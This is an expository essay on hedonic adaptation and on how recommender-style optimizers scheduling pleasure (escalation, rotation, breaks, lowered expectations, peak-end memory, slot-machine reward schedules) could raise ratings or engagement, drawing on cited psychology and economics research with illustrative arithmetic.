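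Longer gaps would not reliably solve this problem. Breaks of 25 minutes between periods of cocaine access made rats work harder for the drug. In the nicotine experiments that Koob describes, rats with 48 hours between sessions worked harder than rats with daily sessions.

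## A planner that maximizes total pleasure: escalation, rotation, rest or relief

Suppose a planner knows exactly how a person's liking fades and recovers, and chooses a whole series of stimuli to maximize their total liking. The music service would then plan a month of songs at once instead of picking only the next one. Such a planner raises the dose only if a rising dose gives the most total pleasure, which depends on how liking fades.

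### Adaptation to an accustomed level

The simplest rule is a simplified version of Helson's theory. Let *s* be the strength of the stimulus and *h* the level the person is used to. Liking is the difference, *L* = *s* − *h*, and after each step *h* moves a fraction *a* of the way towards *s*. The numbers below are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements or published results.

With *a* = 0.5 and *h* starting at 0, a stimulus of 10 gives a liking of 10, and *h* rises to 5. Repeating the same stimulus gives likings of 5, 2.5 and 1.25. To hold liking at 10, the planner has to supply 10, 15, 20, 25 and so on, adding 5 at each step.

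Most suppliers can't do that, so suppose the planner has 40 units to spread over four steps.

| Supply at each step | Liking at each step | Total liking |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 12, 8, 4 | 16, 4, −2, −5 | 13 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 18.75 |
| 4, 8, 12, 16 | 4, 6, 7, 7.5 | 24.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 40 | 0, 0, 0, 40 | 40 |

The rising order gives more total pleasure than equal shares, and the falling order gives the least. A unit supplied at the last step counts in full because it can't reduce the pleasure of any later step. A unit supplied one step earlier is worth half as much, and one supplied two steps earlier a quarter. The best plan is therefore to save everything for the end. Hardly anyone would want to live that way, which suggests that the rule is too simple. In practice, a stimulus ten times as strong rarely gives ten times the pleasure, so a sensible planner would spread the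 supply out more.

Under this rule, each step raises *h* by *a* times the liking at that step, so total liking over any period equals the rise in *h* divided by *a*. In the rising plan, *h* ends at 12.25, so total liking is 12.25 divided by 0.5, or 24.5. If the stimulus can never exceed 10, neither can *h*, and total liking can never exceed 20, however long the schedule runs. A schedule that returns *h* to its starting value produces zero total liking, because the disappointments as *h* falls cancel the pleasures as it rises.

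Under this rule, only escalation can keep total liking growing, but this result depends on adaptation being complete. Suppose people get used to only 80% of their accustomed level, so that *L* = *s* − 0.8*h*. A constant stimulus of 10 then settles at a liking of 2. Holding liking at 10 still requires a rising stimulus, but it levels off at 50, or at 20 if people get used to only half. Endless escalation is therefore necessary only when adaptation is complete, and the lasting effects of unemployment, disability and Swedish lottery prizes are reasons to doubt that it usually is.

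### When going without pays

The planner could also alternate a stimulus of 10 with nothing. With *a* = 0.5, *h* eventually alternates between about 3.3 and 6.7, and the person's liking is about 6.7 each time the stimulus returns. If the person misses the stimulus in proportion to *h*, each "off" step feels like −6.7 and cancels the pleasure exactly, as the identity requires. If absence feels neutral, liking averages about 3.3 per step, whereas liking for a constant stimulus fades to zero.

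Resting a favourite song does little harm because most people don't suffer when it isn't playing, but someone used to a heated house suffers when the heating goes off. If losses hurt twice as much as equal gains please, each cycle of warmth and cold leaves the person 6.7 worse off than if the planner had done nothing. Withdrawal from a drug could make the net loss even larger.

Longer rests make each exposure more pleasant but can lower total pleasure. If steps without the stimulus feel neutral and it comes only every third step, liking on its return rises to about 8.6, but the average over all steps falls to about 2.9. A planner that maximizes the best moment will therefore deprive people for longer than one that maximizes the total.

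Incomplete adaptation weakens the case for deprivation. If people adapt to only part of the level they usually receive, constant supply keeps some of its value, and alternation gives up that value half the time. With the same numbers, alternation produces more total pleasure only if people adapt to more than 60% of that level.

An optimizer that collects ratings only while the stimulus is present would record 6.7 whether absence was neutral or miserable, and would choose deprivation over constant supply in both cases. Breaks can make television more enjoyable, but they also made rats work harder for cocaine, and a planner that adds up only liking would not count that increased wanting as a harm.

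### Rotating items that tire separately

A planner can fill otherwise empty steps with other items. In the model of Leqi and colleagues, each item has its own satiation level. Playing an item raises its level by one unit, and a fixed fraction of the satiation, called the retention, carries over to the next step. Liking is the item's base reward minus a penalty, which is its satiation level multiplied by a number that sets how strongly satiation reduces liking.

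Suppose the base reward is 10, retention is 0.5 and influence is 4. Playing one song four times gives rewards of 10, 8, 7 and 6.5, a total of 31.5. Alternating two equally good songs gives 10, 10, 9 and 9, a total of 38, without making either song louder.

The benefit of adding more songs shrinks quickly. With the same numbers, repeating one song forever leaves liking at 6 per play. Rotating two songs raises it to about 8.7, three to 9.4 and four to 9.7. A small catalogue is enough if liking recovers this fast, but not if it takes months, as it does for some main dishes.

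Leqi and colleagues prove that rotation is best when all items are identical. This means a planner can rotate items optimally by always picking the one people would like most at that moment, without looking ahead or knowing how fast people tire. The short-sighted music service would therefore rest its songs if it had others just as good.

Planning ahead matters when the items differ, because a mediocre song can be worth playing to give a better one time to recover. Leqi and colleagues prove this with an example that can be restated using the numbers above and a weaker song worth only 6.5 when fresh. A service that always plays the currently best song plays the favourite three times, for 10, 8 and 7, and gets 6.5 from either song at the fourth step. If it plays the weaker song third instead, it loses half a point at that step, but the favourite recovers to 8.5 by the fourth. The total rises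 from 31.5 to 33.

Finding the best order of many different items is hard because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Leqi and colleagues show that a planner can get close to the best result by optimizing one block of steps at a time. If each block is about as long as the square root of the whole schedule, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the schedule gets longer. The planner also has to learn how quickly the pleasure from each item fades, which their algorithm does by playing each item to the user repeatedly at the start.

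Rotation works only if people tire of each item separately. Under the rule *L* = *s* − *h*, two songs of strength 10 raise the same accustomed level, so alternating them is no better than repeating one. Where repetition increases liking, a planner should keep showing the same item instead of rotating. In the formula that Curmei and colleagues propose for this effect, called mere exposure, each showing moves a person's tastes a fixed fraction of the way towards the item shown. They offer their formulas as examples that still need testing against real behaviour, and recommend simulating several before trusting a system built on one.

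### Breaks that increase visits

Sometimes the planner has nothing fresh to offer, or people tire of the whole service rather than particular items. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) study when a platform should interrupt its users. They use the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe predators and prey, with visits as the predator and the user's interest as the prey. Interest makes visits more frequent, but consuming content uses up interest, which grows back with time. A platform that serves as much as it can may therefore deplete users' interest, much as overfishing depletes a fish stock.

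Let *β* be how strongly good recommendations draw a fully interested user back, and *α* how quickly the habit of visiting decays without them. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that the long-run visit rate is highest when the platform suggests a break on a share 1 − 2*α*/*β* of visits, or on none if that number is negative. Breaks therefore help only with the users whom the service draws back most strongly, those whose *β* is more than twice *α*. If *β* is smaller than *α*, the user eventually leaves no matter what the platform does.

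The published equations also imply that suggesting breaks can increase visits while reducing the number of items people consume. In an example worked out from these equations, *β* is four times *α*, so the platform should suggest a break on half of all visits. Compared with a platform that never suggests breaks, visits rise by a third, but the number of items consumed falls by a third because half of the visits now end in a suggestion to stop. Interest doubles, from a quarter of its maximum to half.

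Whether users enjoy themselves more depends on what "interest" means. If the pleasure of each item is proportional to interest, total pleasure also rises by a third, since people consume fewer items but like each one twice as much. But in the model, interest determines how soon people come back, which is closer to wanting. The same schedule could therefore strengthen the urge to return without making anything more enjoyable. Saig and Rosenfeld argue that long-term engagement is closely tied to well-being, but their model has no separate measure of well-being to test this.

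They tested the method on simulated visits by 1,000 users, based on real film ratings from the MovieLens website. It raised engagement by 5.98% over a policy without breaks. A simpler policy that forced a break whenever use passed a threshold raised it by 5.74%, but only with the best threshold, chosen in hindsight. A slightly lower threshold did more harm than good. The simulated users followed a step-by-step version of the same equations, so the result shows that the method can find good break rates for users who behave this way, but it doesn't show that real people do.

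### Lowering expectations

In *L* = *s* − *h*, lowering *h* by 10 raises liking as much as raising *s* by 10, and it may be far easier. The planner could lower *h* by warning people that the next song is poor. Whether this would work depends on how much of the pleasure comes from the reward itself and how much from surprise.

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, measured this with small gambles. While in a brain scanner, 26 people each made 150 choices between a guaranteed sum and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they rated how happy they felt at that moment. They won money overall, but their average happiness did not rise, going from 60 out of 100 at the start to 54 at the end, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

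The researchers fitted this equation:

happiness = *w*₀ + *w*₁CR + *w*₂EV + *w*₃RPE

CR stands for the certain sums a person has accepted, EV for the expected values of the gambles they have chosen, and RPE for reward prediction errors, the differences between the gambles' payouts and their expected values. Each is a running total in which older trials count for less. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ show how much each total matters, and *w*₀ is the person's baseline. On average, a trial counted 0.61 times as much as the one after it, so a win five trials back had about 8% of the effect of a new one.

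All three weights were positive, and the weight on surprise was larger than the weight on expectation. The equation explained about 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings. The same pattern appeared in a smartphone version with 18,420 unpaid players. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, 2021), a preregistered replication, mostly confirmed the results, according to FORRT's catalogue of replications (*A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*).

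Expectations therefore have two opposite effects. Looking forward to a good gamble is pleasant in itself, and people were happier after choosing one even if they never learned the outcome. But a high expectation makes the outcome more likely to disappoint. Surprise has the larger weight, so the disappointment outweighs the pleasure of anticipation. If the weights are 0.5 for expectation and 1 for surprise, a fully expected prize of 10 adds 5 to someone's happiness, ignoring the fading of older trials. If they expected only 4, the same prize adds 8, with 2 from anticipation and 6 from surprise. The planner can therefore add 3 points by lowering the expectation, without improving the prize.

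Rutledge and colleagues give the example of an airline that has to announce a one-hour delay. If it first tells passengers that there is a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, the expected delay is three hours, and one hour then comes as a relief. According to their equation, the average passenger should end up happier than if there had been no delay. They add that mentioning the extreme possibility might have other bad consequences for the airline. The trick also depends on passengers believing the forecast. If the airline always predicts the worst, they will learn to discount its warnings and will no longer be pleasantly surprised by shorter delays.

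Taken literally, the equation does not describe a hedonic treadmill. A guaranteed pound on every trial keeps happiness about 2.6 times *w*₁ higher for as long as the pounds arrive, because the equation has no term comparing guaranteed sums with what the person is used to. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that people might update their expectations when rewards change permanently, which would produce a treadmill, but the odds in their task stayed the same throughout.

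Later work casts doubt on using bigger prizes to create surprise. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Happiness depended on whether people won more or less often than they had come to expect, which was useful information about the task, but not on surprises that taught them nothing about how to choose. A planner using this result would give more weight to how predictable its rewards are than to how large they are.

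Low expectations also have a drawback, because they reduce the dissatisfaction that makes people look for something better. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) shows this with simulated agents, simple programs that learn by trial and error. The agents moved around a grid of 49 squares, one of which held food. Some agents learned only from the food itself. Others learned from the difference between each reward and either a fixed aspiration level or what they had come to expect.

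Agents with a high aspiration level of 0.9 collected 2,097 units of food reward on average, compared with 1,322 for agents that learned from food alone. An empty square, worth 0, fell 0.9 short of the aspiration level, so the agents soon rated it as bad and moved on to squares they hadn't tried. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be mildly rewarded by every empty square and would probably never discover the food. When the food moved every 1,250 steps, agents that used both aspirations and expectations collected 2,846 units, compared with 840 for agents that learned from food alone, which kept returning to the old location long after the food had gone.

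Dubey and colleagues use an agent's satisfaction with each reward, after these comparisons, as a rough measure of its momentary happiness, while acknowledging that this ignores the difference between liking and wanting. On this measure, the agents with the lowest aspirations were very happy but performed badly, while the agents that collected the most food tended to be unhappy at times. A planner that maximized happiness ratings alone would therefore choose agents that are content on empty squares.

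High aspirations also caused problems. In a larger grid, where reaching the food sent an agent back to the start, agents with a fixed aspiration level came to dislike the starting squares so much that they began to avoid the food. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through raised their average total from 132 to 145. Aspirations that help someone search can do harm once the search is over, and a planner that lowered them at that point could improve both performance and mood.

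### Creating a need in order to relieve it

The airline's warning creates a worry and then removes it. A planner could do the same with hunger, loneliness or withdrawal, and collect high ratings each time it brings relief. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, provide a model in which this doesn't increase total reward. In the model, an animal has an ideal internal state, such as a certain body temperature or blood sugar level, and its drive measures how far it is from that state. The reward of an event is the amount by which it reduces drive, and an event that increases drive is a punishment of the corresponding size.

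Without discounting, total reward then depends only on the starting and finishing states. If a planner raises a person's need from 0 to 10 and then brings it back to 0, the person gets rewards of −10 and +10, which add up to zero. Keramati and Gutkin point out that an animal that didn't discount would be indifferent between going straight to its ideal state and taking a detour that threatened its life.

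Discounting removes this indifference. If the animal values a reward one step later at 90% of an immediate one, the detour is worth −10 + 9 = −1. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with any such discounting, the plan that collects the most reward also keeps discounted drive as low as possible. They compare this to a walker who has an hour to get from one point on a hill to another and minds being high up now more than being high up later. The walker should go down at once and stay at the bottom for as long as possible. A planner using this model would relieve needs promptly and would never create one just to relieve it.

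The protection disappears if the planner counts only the relief. An app that makes its users anxious about missing messages and then asks how pleased they are to receive one records the +10 of relief but not the −10 of anxiety. An optimizer that tests many schedules and keeps the ones with the highest ratings on delivery could arrive at this by trial and error, without anyone intending it.

A planner that counts pleasure per serving gets the same wrong answer even when it measures each serving correctly. Suppose drive is the square of the distance from the ideal state. One unit of food given to someone who is one unit short reduces drive from 1 to 0, a reward of 1. The same food given to someone five units short reduces drive from 25 to 16, a reward of 9. The planner can make each serving nine times as rewarding by letting people go hungry first, although the added hunger raises drive by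 more than the serving reduces it.

Keramati and Gutkin also model reward that doesn't match real need by adding a fixed bonus for very tasty food, which the animal gets whether or not it is hungry. Their simulated animals keep eating past the ideal state and settle above it. If drive is the square of the distance from the ideal state, the bonus has the same effect as moving that state upwards. They suggest, but don't model, that an ideal state that shifts with experience could also explain drug tolerance, which resembles Koob's account of a changing baseline. Their theory applies only to rewards that the body regulates. They leave social contact and novelty, which are among the main things that digital products supply, for future work.

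### Habits, satiation and addiction in economics

Economists have combined several of these rules in models of people who plan their own consumption. In *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, Baucells and Sarin (2007) model a person with an accustomed level that rises with consumption and a satiation level that fades with time. Consumption below the accustomed level feels like a loss. They expect satiation to matter more over short intervals, such as between meals, and habit to matter more over long ones, as when someone gets used to expensive restaurants.

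Their results both support and correct the simple schedules. With habit alone, the best plan still rises over time, as in the four-step example, but the person no longer saves everything for the last step because the model has diminishing returns. With satiation alone, the best plan is U-shaped, with high consumption at the start, before satiation has built up, and at the end, when satiation can no longer reduce later pleasure. With two goods and both effects, the person alternates between the goods while the amounts increase, so rotation and escalation are compatible. For example, a diner may need a different dish every night and also move to a better restaurant each year.

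The model also shows that a person's willingness to consume can stay the same while their pleasure falls. Suppose someone has already consumed one unit, which has created half a unit of habit and half a unit of satiation, and that pleasure follows a square-root curve. Without either effect, a second unit would give a pleasure of 1, and skipping it would give 0. With both, the second unit gives only about 0.29, and skipping it gives about −0.71. In both cases, consuming the unit gives exactly 1 more than skipping it. A supplier that saw only how much the person would pay for the second unit would therefore notice no change, even though consuming it now gave much less pleasure.

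Baucells and Sarin also examine deliberate abstinence. Going without something for a while creates a craving, and satisfying that craving gives sharper pleasure than the same consumption otherwise would, like a shower after a long hike. They present abstinence as a way to maximize the peak of an experience, but total pleasure may still be lower if going without feels like a loss.

In practice, people plan less well than the model allows because they are bad at predicting how they will adapt. Baucells and Sarin assume that people expect their future state to resemble their present one. A planner that predicts adaptation accurately could protect people from disappointment, or sell them upgrades they will soon stop noticing.

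In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) ask whether someone who foresees all this could still become addicted. In their model, past consumption builds up a stock that decays over time. If the good is harmful, a larger stock makes the person worse off at any given level of consumption, which is a form of tolerance. They call a person potentially addicted if consuming more now leads the person to consume more later. This happens only if a larger stock raises the value of an extra unit by enough to outweigh the future harm that unit does.

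The rule *L* = *s* − *h* fails this test because past use doesn't increase the value of an extra unit of stimulus. A higher accustomed level lowers liking, but one more unit of stimulus still adds exactly one unit of pleasure. The rule does produce tolerance and a rising best plan, so a planner can have good reason to escalate without the person being addicted in Becker and Murphy's sense.

If the test is met strongly enough, consumption has a tipping point. As a made-up example, suppose half the stock decays each period and the person always consumes the stock minus 5. At a stock of 10, they consume 5, which exactly replaces what decays. From a stock of 11, consumption goes 6, 6.5, 7.25 and keeps rising. From 9, it goes 4, 3.5, 2.75 and keeps falling until the person quits. A stressful event that pushes someone just past the tipping point could therefore have lasting effects.

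Becker and Murphy show that consumption can keep growing like this even for someone who foresees the consequences and cares a good deal about the future. Caring less about the future makes addiction to harmful goods more likely, because the costs arrive after the pleasure. But in Keramati and Gutkin's model, it discourages creating needs, because the discomfort comes before the relief. An impatient planner will therefore avoid making people hungry just to feed them later, but it may readily give them a pleasure now that leaves them with a craving next month.

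The calculation assumes that the person who enjoys the early pleasure also suffers the later harm and gives it proper weight. A supplier that plans only one quarter ahead can leave out most of that harm. In Becker and Murphy's model, strong addictions end only when people stop abruptly, so if a planner slightly reduced a heavy user's dose, consumption could climb again.

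## Colonoscopies and cold water: the pleasure of the moment against the memory of it

A planner that adds up pleasure moment by moment needs a running record of how someone feels, or their momentary well-being. Most suppliers instead ask afterwards, with a star rating or a question such as "How was your stay?", and the customer answers from memory. Those answers measure remembered well-being. A supplier could also ask how satisfied people are with their lives, which measures evaluated well-being, as the German panel surveys did. An optimizer that raises one of these may lower another.

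### The longer trial in cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students put each hand in turn in painfully cold water. In the short trial, one hand stayed in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand did the same and then stayed in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32, 22 chose the long trial, even though it included all the pain of the short one and more.

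During each trial, the students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra 30 seconds, and 17 of these chose the long trial, compared with only 5 of the other 11. The milder ending therefore seems to explain the preference. In a repeat without the dial, which might have drawn attention to the ending, 24 of 37 people also chose the long trial.

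On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but this had little influence on their choice. They also disliked the cold, since they all pulled their hands out as soon as they could. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake, because they doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would ask for half a minute of slowly warming water instead.

People can keep making this mistake even with practice. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes an experiment in which people heard ten seconds of unpleasant noise at 78 decibels, and the same noise followed by four quieter seconds at 66. They tended to prefer the longer version, and this did not change over ten choices. But when people compare written descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side, almost all choose the short one. Most suppliers collect ratings of each experience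 separately, which would not reveal the error.

### Peaks, endings and averages

Kahneman explained these results with the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last. The length of the experience therefore hardly affects the judgment, an effect called duration neglect. In an earlier experiment, people judged a series of discomfort ratings of 2, 5 and 8 much worse than the series 2, 5, 8 and 4. The second series has more total discomfort (19 against 15) but a lower peak-end average (6 against 8).

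Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) tested the rule on 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. The patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain. The later rating had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst and final pain, but only 0.03 with duration, even though the procedures lasted from a few minutes to more than an hour. The doctors' views on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure had lasted.

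Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tried to improve patients' memories. For a randomly chosen half of 682 patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but usually less painful than the earlier part of the procedure. The patients did not know which group they were in.

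| Measure | Usual ending | Milder ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered total discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight unpleasant experiences (8 is worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The improvements in memory were modest but unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in return rates over a median of 5.3 years could easily have been chance, and became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and its findings. After that adjustment, the milder ending raised the odds of returning by 41%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 96%. Some patients may also have had no medical need to return, however they remembered the procedure.

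The colonoscopy trial provides weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that memory can improve while total pain rises. Average pain was 3.5 over 27.6 minutes in the group with the milder ending, and 3.7 over 26.8 minutes in the other group. Multiplying pain by duration gives about 97 and 99 pain-minutes. The extra minutes must have added some discomfort, but too little to detect among the ordinary differences between patients.

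Average pain also predicted patients' memories better (a correlation of 0.56) than the worst moment (0.44) or the final minutes (0.33) did alone. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, which combined 174 results from many kinds of experience. The peak-end score correlated strongly with later judgments (0.58), but the plain average did about as well. Both predicted judgments better than the beginning, the least intense moment or the overall trend did. Duration had almost no effect.

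Duration neglect is therefore better supported than the peak-end rule. Averaging can explain the cold-water result too, because adding 30 milder seconds lowers the trial's average discomfort. Tully and Meyvis (2016) argue in *Questioning the End Effect* that people do not inherently give endings extra weight.

### When a good experience gets a weaker ending

If the peak-end rule also applies to pleasure, adding something mildly pleasant to the end of a very pleasant experience should make people remember it as less pleasant. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people short films without plots, some unpleasant and others pleasant, such as views of a coral reef. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. For the pleasant films, the peak-end score correlated at 0.77 with later ratings of overall pleasure, and length made almost no difference after accounting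 for that score.

Do, Rupert and Wolford (2008) reported that a weaker ending reduced pleasure, as predicted. Children collecting sweets at Halloween were less pleased with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with the chocolate bar alone. But *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) failed to reproduce this kind of result in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. Perhaps this is because a second gift, however small, is something extra to own, unlike an extra minute of film.

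The rule also predicts memories of longer pleasures poorly. Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008) found little evidence of it in memories of holidays, as did Rode, Rozin and Durlach (2007) in memories of enjoyable meals. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) studied everyday well-being in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* and found that the influence of peaks and endings depended on how they worded the later question and whether they defined a peak as a moment, a day or a week.

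The uncertainty matters when optimizing for how people remember an experience. Suppose a host can offer three evenings, and guests rate their pleasure from 0 to 10 every hour.

| Hourly ratings | Sum | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| 2, 3, 4, 10 | 19 | 4.75 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 4, 10, 6 | 25 | 5 | 8 |

A host who maximizes the sum chooses the steady evening, while one who maximizes the peak-end score chooses the evening that builds to a climax and sends everyone home then, although they would have enjoyed another hour. That host could even drop the first three hours, since a single hour at 10 gets the same score. But if memory follows the average, the steady evening is again the better choice. The evidence does not settle which host would leave guests with the better memory, because most of it comes from short experiences that people sat through passively,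 whereas a party lasts for hours and guests take part in it.

### The case for adding up moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argue that when pleasure is what matters, an experience should be judged by the sum of its moments. They make three assumptions: adding a period that feels neither good nor bad doesn't make an experience better or worse; making any moment more pleasant never makes the whole worse; and replacing one part with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it. They prove that anyone who accepts all three must rank experiences by adding up the value of each moment over time. The order of the moments then makes no difference, so an experience with moments rated 10, 4, 3, 2 is as good as one with moments rated 2, 3, 4, 10.

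The third assumption is compatible with the fact that how much someone enjoys dessert depends on what they had for dinner, because the theory adds up feelings rather than dishes. If a heavy dinner spoils the dessert, the dessert's rating will already be lower. Adaptation enters the sum in the same way, through lower ratings for whatever has become familiar.

Adding up pleasure and discomfort over time can also reveal harm that people don't notice when they look back. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suspect that duration neglect helps explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction. In an invented example, ten minutes of pleasure at +10 per minute followed by five hours of mild discomfort at −1 per minute add up to 100 − 300 = −200. Someone who remembers how intense each period was but not how long it lasted may still recall the day as good and do the same thing the next day.

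Choices are no more reliable than memories as a guide to experience. The same paper gives the hypothetical example of a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Because he forgets the shocks, he is as likely to use that toaster as the other each morning. People with normal memories make subtler errors. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) consider basing public policy on measured experience instead of stated preferences, because people underestimate how much they will adapt and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about.

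But a good memory can be worth some unpleasantness. In the medical case, Kahneman and colleagues expected few patients to agree in advance to extra pain just to improve their memory of a procedure. Yet patients who had experienced both versions would probably choose the longer one. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, treats this as a moral problem for doctors. A doctor can argue that a better memory may bring the patient back for an examination that could detect cancer, but a hotel that wants a better review doesn't have that justification.

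### Kahneman's doubts

Kahneman lost confidence in the sum as a goal. On Conversations with Tyler (2018), he said he had left happiness research partly because people seem to want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives rather than to maximize their experience. He added that moments vanish and that a memory is "the only thing we get to keep". He did not conclude that life satisfaction was the right goal instead, and later said the problem baffled him.

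Part of the conflict disappears if remembering counts as an experience. Someone who enjoys looking back on a holiday adds more pleasant moments to the total. In the example of the two evenings, the one with the climax falls 13 units short of the steady one, so it would catch up if recalling it brought 13 more units of pleasure over the years. That depends on the person, and Kahneman said that he almost never looked back at old photographs.

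The case for life satisfaction is that it reflects the goals people choose for themselves. A parent or a medical student may accept years of tiredness for something they value more than day-to-day pleasure. But when the behavioural scientist Paul Dolan asked a few hundred students at the London School of Economics which they would prefer, about 60% chose a satisfying life and 40% chose being happy from day to day. Dolan also objects that wanting something does not make it a good standard, since people are often wrong about what will make them happy.

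Others may care about things that none of the three measures captures. According to legend, Vincent van Gogh was miserable for much of his life and had little success to be satisfied with. He might still have preferred that life to a cheerful one without the paintings. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin allow for such preferences by applying their theory only where someone has already judged that pleasure and pain are the relevant standard. They do not claim that this is always so.

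### What more money does depends on the question

Findings about income and happiness can depend heavily on how happiness is measured. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' evaluations of their lives kept rising with income, but that their day-to-day feelings stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. According to Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy*, Kahneman told the newspaper Haaretz in 2018 that wealth adds little happiness once it covers basic needs. But in 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, found that their reported feelings kept improving well above $75,000.

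The two men reanalysed Killingsworth's data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator, and published *Income and Emotional Well-Being* in 2023. They found a plateau at around $100,000 only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people. Happier people's feelings kept improving with income, and among the happiest the improvement accelerated. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because they used yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people answered positively, so the researchers could identify misery from the answers but could not tell the fairly happy from the very happy.

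A similar ceiling could determine whether an optimizer escalates. If a music service collects only a thumbs up or down, its scores will level off once most listeners approve, and it will have little reason to try anything stronger. With a scale from 0 to 100, the service could detect further gains from the same listeners and keep pursuing them.

Average happiness in Killingsworth's data rises with the logarithm of income, so an increase from $50,000 to $100,000 goes with about the same gain as an increase from $100,000 to $200,000. Someone relying on income alone to become happier at a steady rate would need ever larger raises, even without adaptation. But these figures compare different people, so they don't show how long a raise would please the person who got it.

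### Where each target puts the pressure

An optimizer of summed pleasure will tend to lengthen sessions, even when it has no reason to strengthen the stimulus, because every extra minute that feels better than neutral raises the total. Measuring pleasure over the whole day would limit this, because an hour with the product would then have to feel better than the hour with friends that it replaced. A supplier that measures only its own sessions doesn't make that comparison.

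A supplier that optimizes for how people remember an experience has much less reason to make it longer. If the peak-end rule holds, one superb moment can leave as good a memory as a whole evening of pleasure, so the pressure shifts to making that moment stronger. In these experiments, no one had to produce a stronger peak than the week before. A supplier that sought a better rating every week would have to, and if people judge each peak against the best they remember, even matching the old rating could require a stronger one. A well-timed ending is an easier way to improve a memory, since it requires only stopping at the right point, but a supplier paid by the minute loses money by stopping early.

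An optimizer that targets life satisfaction has little reason to make songs louder or food sweeter, because a single pleasure hardly affects it. The lasting gain among Swedish lottery winners also suggests that life satisfaction can resist adaptation. Its weakness as a target is that people compare themselves with others. Kahneman told Haaretz that satisfaction depends largely on "social yardsticks" such as achieving goals and meeting expectations. If one person's promotion raises what their friends expect of themselves, the friends need promotions too to stay as satisfied as they were. An optimizer serving all of them could push everyone to achieve more without leaving anyone more satisfied.

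## Slot machines: reward schedules designed to prolong play

Slot machine owners record how much players bet, how much they lose and how long they stay, rather than asking whether they enjoy themselves. Manufacturers try to raise those figures with the next model. Slot machines therefore show what repeated optimization does when the target is behaviour, which depends on wanting as well as liking.

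### What an hour of play costs

According to *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019), a random number generator determines the result of each spin on a modern slot machine. This program runs through about 4.3 billion values at roughly 1,000 a second. When the player presses the button, the machine takes the current value and displays the reel positions that match it. Earlier spins and the player's skill don't affect the result.

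Return to player is the share of all bets that a game pays back in the long run. At 90%, someone who makes 600 one-dollar spins in an hour bets $600 and loses $60 on average. Doubling the bet or the speed doubles the average hourly loss. The percentage applies to every bet, including bets made with earlier winnings, so a person who brings $100 and keeps betting their winnings can lose all of it on a machine that returns 90%.

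Two games with the same return can feel very different if they differ in hit frequency, the share of spins that pay anything, or in volatility, how widely results vary around the average. Suppose one game pays $1.80 on half of all spins and another pays $900 on one spin in a thousand. Both return 90% on one-dollar bets. A player with $100 will typically get about 1,000 spins on the first game, or an hour and 40 minutes at 600 spins an hour. On the second, nine players in ten will lose everything within ten minutes. Frequent small wins can keep people at a machine longer while the owner keeps the same share of every dollar bet.

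### Why losing runs don't stop people

The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied how the timing of rewards affects behaviour, mostly in rats and pigeons. Under a fixed-ratio schedule of 10, every tenth peck brings food, and pigeons tend to pause after each reward. Under a variable-ratio schedule of 10, the number of pecks required changes each time but averages ten, and the birds peck quickly and rarely pause. *Vitality structures in ‘addictive’ game design* quotes Skinner's remark from the 1950s that the power of such schedules had "long been known to the proprietors of gambling establishments".

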